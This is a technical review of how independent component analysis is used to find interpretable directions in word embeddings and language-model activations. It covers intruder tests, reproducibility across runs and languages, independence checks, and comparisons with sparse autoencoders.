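A word embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word, trained so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A single entry in the list rarely means anything, so researchers have used ICA to look for directions that have a meaning, first in embeddings and later in the activations of language models. Nobody knows the true directions in either case, so these studies cannot measure how accurately ICA recovers them. They check whether people can interpret the components, whether the same components appear in other runs or languages, and whether they are useful for other tasks.

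### Components of word embeddings

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-dimensional embeddings with word2vec, mostly on news and parliamentary text. They then ran FastICA with 512 components, treating each word as one sample, and assigned each word to the component where it had the largest absolute value. In about 70 per cent of the components, most of the assigned words had values with the same sign. They expected these components to be meaningful and the others to be mostly noise.

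The word intruder test measures how interpretable a component is. A reader sees the four words that score highest on a component in one direction, plus a fifth word that scores highly on a different component. If the four share a meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. Three people found the intruder in 42 per cent of cases for ICA components and 31 per cent for the original word2vec dimensions; guessing would give 20 per cent.

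The score of 42 per cent understates how many components are readable, because the test covered both directions of every component and most have a meaning in only one. If readers always succeed when the four words belong together and guess otherwise, 27 per cent of the directions are readable, which would be a little over half of the components with one readable direction each. Language models did better on the same kind of test. GPT-4 found 524 of the 1,024 intruders for ICA and 273 for word2vec. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on PCA components than on the original dimensions.

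Multiplying each word's values on a component for sounds and one for animals gives the highest scores to words such as "growl", "barking" and "purr". Other components reflect the corpus more than the language, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) proposes treating a word's meaning as a set of independent yes-or-no features, which ICA would extract from the embedding.

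### The same axes in different languages

If the components don't just reflect quirks of one dataset, similar ones should appear in other datasets. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on embeddings of seven languages, with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions for each. They paired components from different languages by how strongly their values correlated across translated words. Every language had components for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. PCA components matched much less well across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found matches between English word embeddings and the activations of BERT, an early language model, and between word embeddings and the outputs of five image models.

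The match between languages' axes is stronger evidence than readable labels. If whitened embeddings were Gaussian, ICA would return an arbitrary rotation for each language, and there would be no reason for the axes to match. The embeddings must therefore contain non-Gaussian structure that the languages share.

The ICA components were also easier to interpret than those from PCA or varimax, an older method that rotates axes towards sparsity. One version of the intruder test compares how far the intruder's embedding lies from those of the top words with how far the top words' embeddings lie from one another. On this test, ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and PCA 1.13.

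ICA translates words less accurately than Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest when they call it comparable to supervised methods. When they used the matched axes to translate English words, the top-ranked answer was correct in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for a linear map fitted to translation pairs. After they distorted each language's embeddings with a random linear transformation, ICA still scored 19 per cent, level with a method that fits only a rotation, while the general linear map scored 55 per cent. The distortion does not affect ICA because whitening undoes it up to a rotation. Although ICA can be fitted to each language without translation pairs, matching the axes requires them.

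### Which components come back

FastICA starts from random directions, so different runs can give different components. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) measured this variation in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They ran ICA ten times on the same type of 300-dimensional embeddings for each of English, Japanese and Chinese, then used a procedure called Icasso to group each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters. A cluster's quality score is the average similarity between its members minus their average similarity to components outside it. The score exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese.

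Well under half of the components were highly reproducible, even on identical data. One possible reason is that many of the remaining dimensions are close to Gaussian, so ICA would choose the axes among them almost arbitrarily in each run.

Li and colleagues then looked for components that the languages share. They took 118 components from each language, including some Japanese and Chinese components below the 0.8 threshold. Of these 354 components, 120 fell into 47 groups that spanned at least two languages, and 26 of the groups covered all three. The criterion was lenient because, with this many words, a correlation of about 0.11 counted as significant. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether each group had a common meaning. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.364, which Li and colleagues read as fair agreement between the components and human judgement. But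 kappa measures only how much the judges agreed with one another, and they could have agreed that a group had no common meaning.

### Testing independence directly

None of these results shows that the components are independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) tested this on 300-dimensional English embeddings in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*. For each pair of unit-variance components sᵢ and sⱼ, they averaged sᵢ²sⱼ² over all words. Independence requires this average to be 1, the same requirement that applied to the two coins and their rotated outputs.

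Unrelated components came close to 1, the value for independent components. For example, a component for dishes and one for philosophers and other historical figures gave 0.99. But the dishes component gave 1.93 with one for beer, and a component for DNA and proteins gave 2.32 with one for acids. Since the components are uncorrelated, subtracting 1 gives their fourth-order cross-cumulant, which is 1.32 for the last pair. It is this high because words such as "ribose" have large values on both components.

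Components that are more strongly dependent tend to be closer in meaning. Oyama and colleagues took 100 components and asked GPT-4o mini whether each was more closely related to the component with which it had the highest average of sᵢ²sⱼ² or to one chosen from the bottom 30 per cent. GPT-4o mini chose the first in 69 per cent of comparisons and the second in 27 per cent.

If these embeddings were an invertible mixture of independent sources, a successful ICA fit would have produced independent outputs. Either the ICA model is wrong for these embeddings or FastICA missed the solution. The dependence follows the words' meanings, which suggests that the model is wrong. Words about biochemistry, for example, combine biology and chemistry.

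### A baseline for sparse autoencoders

Researchers first applied ICA to language-model activations mainly as a baseline for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE features with ICA components, PCA components, random directions and single coordinates in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each direction, GPT-4 read passages that activated it strongly and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's activations on other passages. The direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

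SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives and scored about the same as the SAE in layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about four million activations, less data than they gave PCA and the SAEs.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that SAE features with higher kurtosis tended to have better explanations, though the correlation is weak (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in a table). Their explanation fits the theory of ICA. Interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so a direction that picks out a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails.

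Liu and Han argue that such comparisons underestimated ICA because the baseline used the standard FastICA program from the scikit-learn library without adapting it to language-model activations. In their own trials, the standard program failed to converge on most layers of GPT-2 Small, which partly supports this argument. But they did not repeat the comparison on Pythia-70M, so it is unclear how much a better fit would have raised ICA's score there.

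### ICA Lens: getting FastICA to settle

*ICA Lens* is the most thorough attempt so far to use ICA on language models. Liu and Han wanted a method that needs less training than SAEs. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens for each SAE. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, sampled at random positions in a general text collection.

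Liu and Han rescale the activations to unit length because a few tokens produce enormous norms, which slow FastICA down or keep it from settling. FastICA also normally counts as converged only when every component has stopped moving, so a few oscillating components can spoil a whole layer. If this strict rule fails, Liu and Han accept a layer in which 95 per cent of the components have settled, and mark the rest as unstable. The number of GPT-2 layers accepted, out of 12, was:

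| Activations | Strict rule only | With the 95 per cent rule as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 6 |
| rescaled to unit length | 8 | 10 |

When a layer fails both rules, the program halves the number of components and tries again.

Convergence does not show that there was enough data, because FastICA can converge on chance patterns in a small sample as readily as on real structure. With only 1,000 activations, barely more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, 9 layers met the strict rule after rescaling, compared with 8 when a million activations were used.

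Rescaling also changes the model. If x = As, then

x/‖x‖ = A(s/‖x‖),

and every source has been divided by the same random number. Even if the original sources were independent, the rescaled ones generally are not. (If the original sources already shared a scale, rescaling might remove some of their dependence.) Liu and Han did not measure the dependence between their components, as Oyama and colleagues did for word embeddings, so their results do not tell us whether the activations come from independent sources.

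### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of direction on the same rescaled activations: ICA components, the directions that public SAEs use to rebuild activations, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were clearly less Gaussian, and ICA components were the least Gaussian. ICA was bound to find strongly non-Gaussian directions because it searches for them. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't measure kurtosis.

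The components' excess kurtosis is also far above the 0.6 or so that a direction in GPT-2 Small can gain just by pointing at one of the million activations. Among the 50 GPT-2 components that Liu and Han sampled for labelling, the median was about 24, and all but three were above 5. This is evidence that most components reflect real structure, but it does not show how precisely ICA estimated their directions. Liu and Han report no comparison of ICA fits to two separate samples, which would help to measure that precision.

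They measured how much preceding text each component depends on, to find out what it responds to. They took about 20 passages that strongly activated a component and cut each one down to its last token, then its last two, and so on up to eleven. For each passage, they recorded the shortest piece after which the component was still among the 15 strongest and had the same sign. The average length of these pieces is the component's effective receptive field.

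Most components in early layers need only a token or two. Later layers have more components that depend on context, but those with the longest receptive fields are often most common in the middle layers. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. For example, a GPT-2 component for the word "after" needs one token and has an excess kurtosis of 298. Another, which responds when a section header repeats an earlier one, needs about eight tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 23.

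This may explain why components with higher kurtosis tend to have better explanations. A component that responds to one word is easy to describe from a few examples, whereas whatever activates a contextual component may lie outside the passage the reader sees. If so, choosing features by kurtosis will favour simple ones, and a component with modest kurtosis may be just as real. One exception to the pattern is a Qwen component for memorised strings in code, which has an excess kurtosis of 184 but was usually not recovered within eleven tokens.

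### Can people read the components?

Liu and Han sampled 50 converged components from each model, including some from the input embedding layer, and labelled the side of each component with the strongest activation. When the pattern was unclear from the strongest examples, the annotator also looked at weaker and opposite-sign ones. The annotator wrote new prompts to test each label. Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to phrases, spelling, sentence structure, topics such as immigration policy, or repetition.

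The prompts are the best part of this evidence because they test the labels on text not used in the fit. In "The puppy ran after the ball", the component for "after" scored −22.7, the strongest score of any component at that word. Replacing "after" with "through" changed the component's score to 1.5 and its rank to 21st.

A second annotator then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with fresh prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This annotator saw each label before judging it, so the check shows that the labels are defensible, but not that two people would independently choose the same ones.

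Liu and Han also followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In the input embedding, all four have the same components. In later layers of GPT-2, the first river bank activates components for water, place and sitting. The second, in "then a bank of earth", still activates components for finance and investment. At that point the model has not yet processed "of earth", and the preceding words are about a bank with accounts and vaults.

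The audit did not include random or PCA directions as a control, so we don't know how many labels the same procedure would have produced for them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows why a control matters. It trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, then scored automatically written descriptions of their features by how well they predicted where the features were active. The random network also produced high scores, even though its features did not reappear when training was repeated with a different seed. A random network still receives real words as input, and a direction that responds to one word is easy to describe. Labels of this kind can therefore be accurate without showing anything the model has learned.

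### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs, to see whether ICA components are useful as well as readable. They used two layers of each model and split every component into a positive and a negative feature, because SAE features are never negative.

The first test, sparse probing, picks the few features that best separate texts in one category, such as world news, from other texts. It then trains a simple classifier on those features. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, another method that needs little training. On one Gemma layer, smaller SAE dictionaries did worse than ICA, so a compact dictionary alone does not explain ICA's performance.

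The second test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the features most closely tied to one category and measures how this affects classifiers for that category and for the others. Ideally, only the intended classifier gets worse. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test deleted a small or moderate number of features. With larger numbers, the SAEs did as well as ICA and sometimes better. Liu and Han attribute this to ICA's smaller dictionary, since deleting the same number of features removes a much larger share of its components.

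They caution against relying on this second test alone, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin which found that the test's results can depend heavily on the benchmark's settings. ICA also divides an activation among far fewer components than an SAE has features, so a single component may hold information that an SAE spreads over several features. An advantage for ICA when only a few components are used may therefore partly reflect this coarser division rather than better directions.

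The two methods find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han took the column of the estimated mixing matrix and found the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. Most components had a moderate match, and this held at every depth. They give nine examples, the lowest, middle and highest match in each model's sample:

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
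|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some overlap occurs by chance in such large dictionaries. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions. The lowest GPT-2 match is therefore no better than chance, but 0.44 is well above it. Consistent with this, on the text that activated each ICA component most strongly, the matching SAE feature was inactive for the three lowest matches and active for the other six.

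Even closely matched ICA components and SAE features can activate differently across a sentence. In a GPT-2 example about depositing a cheque at a bank, SAE features mostly responded to single tokens, while some ICA components stayed active over several related words. Either could better describe what GPT-2 represents.

ICA Lens does not address superposition. FastICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, 768 for GPT-2 Small, whereas the public SAEs have tens of thousands of features. If a layer is in superposition, the 768 components are at best some of its features, probably ones that are unusually strong or rare. In the earlier example with 7,680 equally strong features, even the best linear readout had an excess kurtosis of only 0.98, far below that of the components here. Liu and Han name overcomplete ICA as a next step.

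### Other uses of ICA on language models

Three further papers use a method from brain imaging to look for sets of neurons that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the signals of a model's neurons like those from an fMRI scan and uses ICA to split them into functional networks. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) looks for such networks to preserve them when shrinking a model. *FNF* (2026) compares the networks of two language models to judge whether they belong to the same family.

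The last two use spatial ICA, which treats neurons the way fMRI analysis treats voxels, so they assume independence between maps over the neurons. ICA Lens assumes independence between values that change from token to token. Success at recognising related models is therefore little evidence about whether features are independent.

Stability matters more for a study of text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) fitted ICA to 25 models' embeddings of paired texts, such as English sentences and their translations. If a model represents language along one direction, a sentence and its translation should differ mostly in one component. The researchers measured how concentrated the difference was and compared it with the models' benchmark scores.

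For translation, how concentrated the difference was correlated closely with performance. With 64 components, the rank correlation across models was between 0.84 and 0.94 for all ten language pairs. For questions and answers from the web, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.75 depending on the language, so a concentrated difference doesn't predict performance in general.

Myntti and colleagues also refitted ICA from eight random starts for four of the models, using 32 components and the translation data, to check whether the component with the largest difference stayed the same. It was highly stable in all ten language pairs for two of the models, in nine for a third and in seven for the fourth. In one of the exceptions, six runs agreed on one component and the other two on a different one.

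These results are better than those Li and colleagues obtained for word embeddings, but the test was easier. It followed only the most prominent of 32 components, and Myntti and colleagues chose translation because it reliably produces a prominent component. Fits with many more components showed no clear peak or failed to converge, which they attribute to small and uniform datasets of at most 5,000 pairs. Because all eight runs used the same texts, they show how much the result depends on the random start, but not how much it would change with a new sample.
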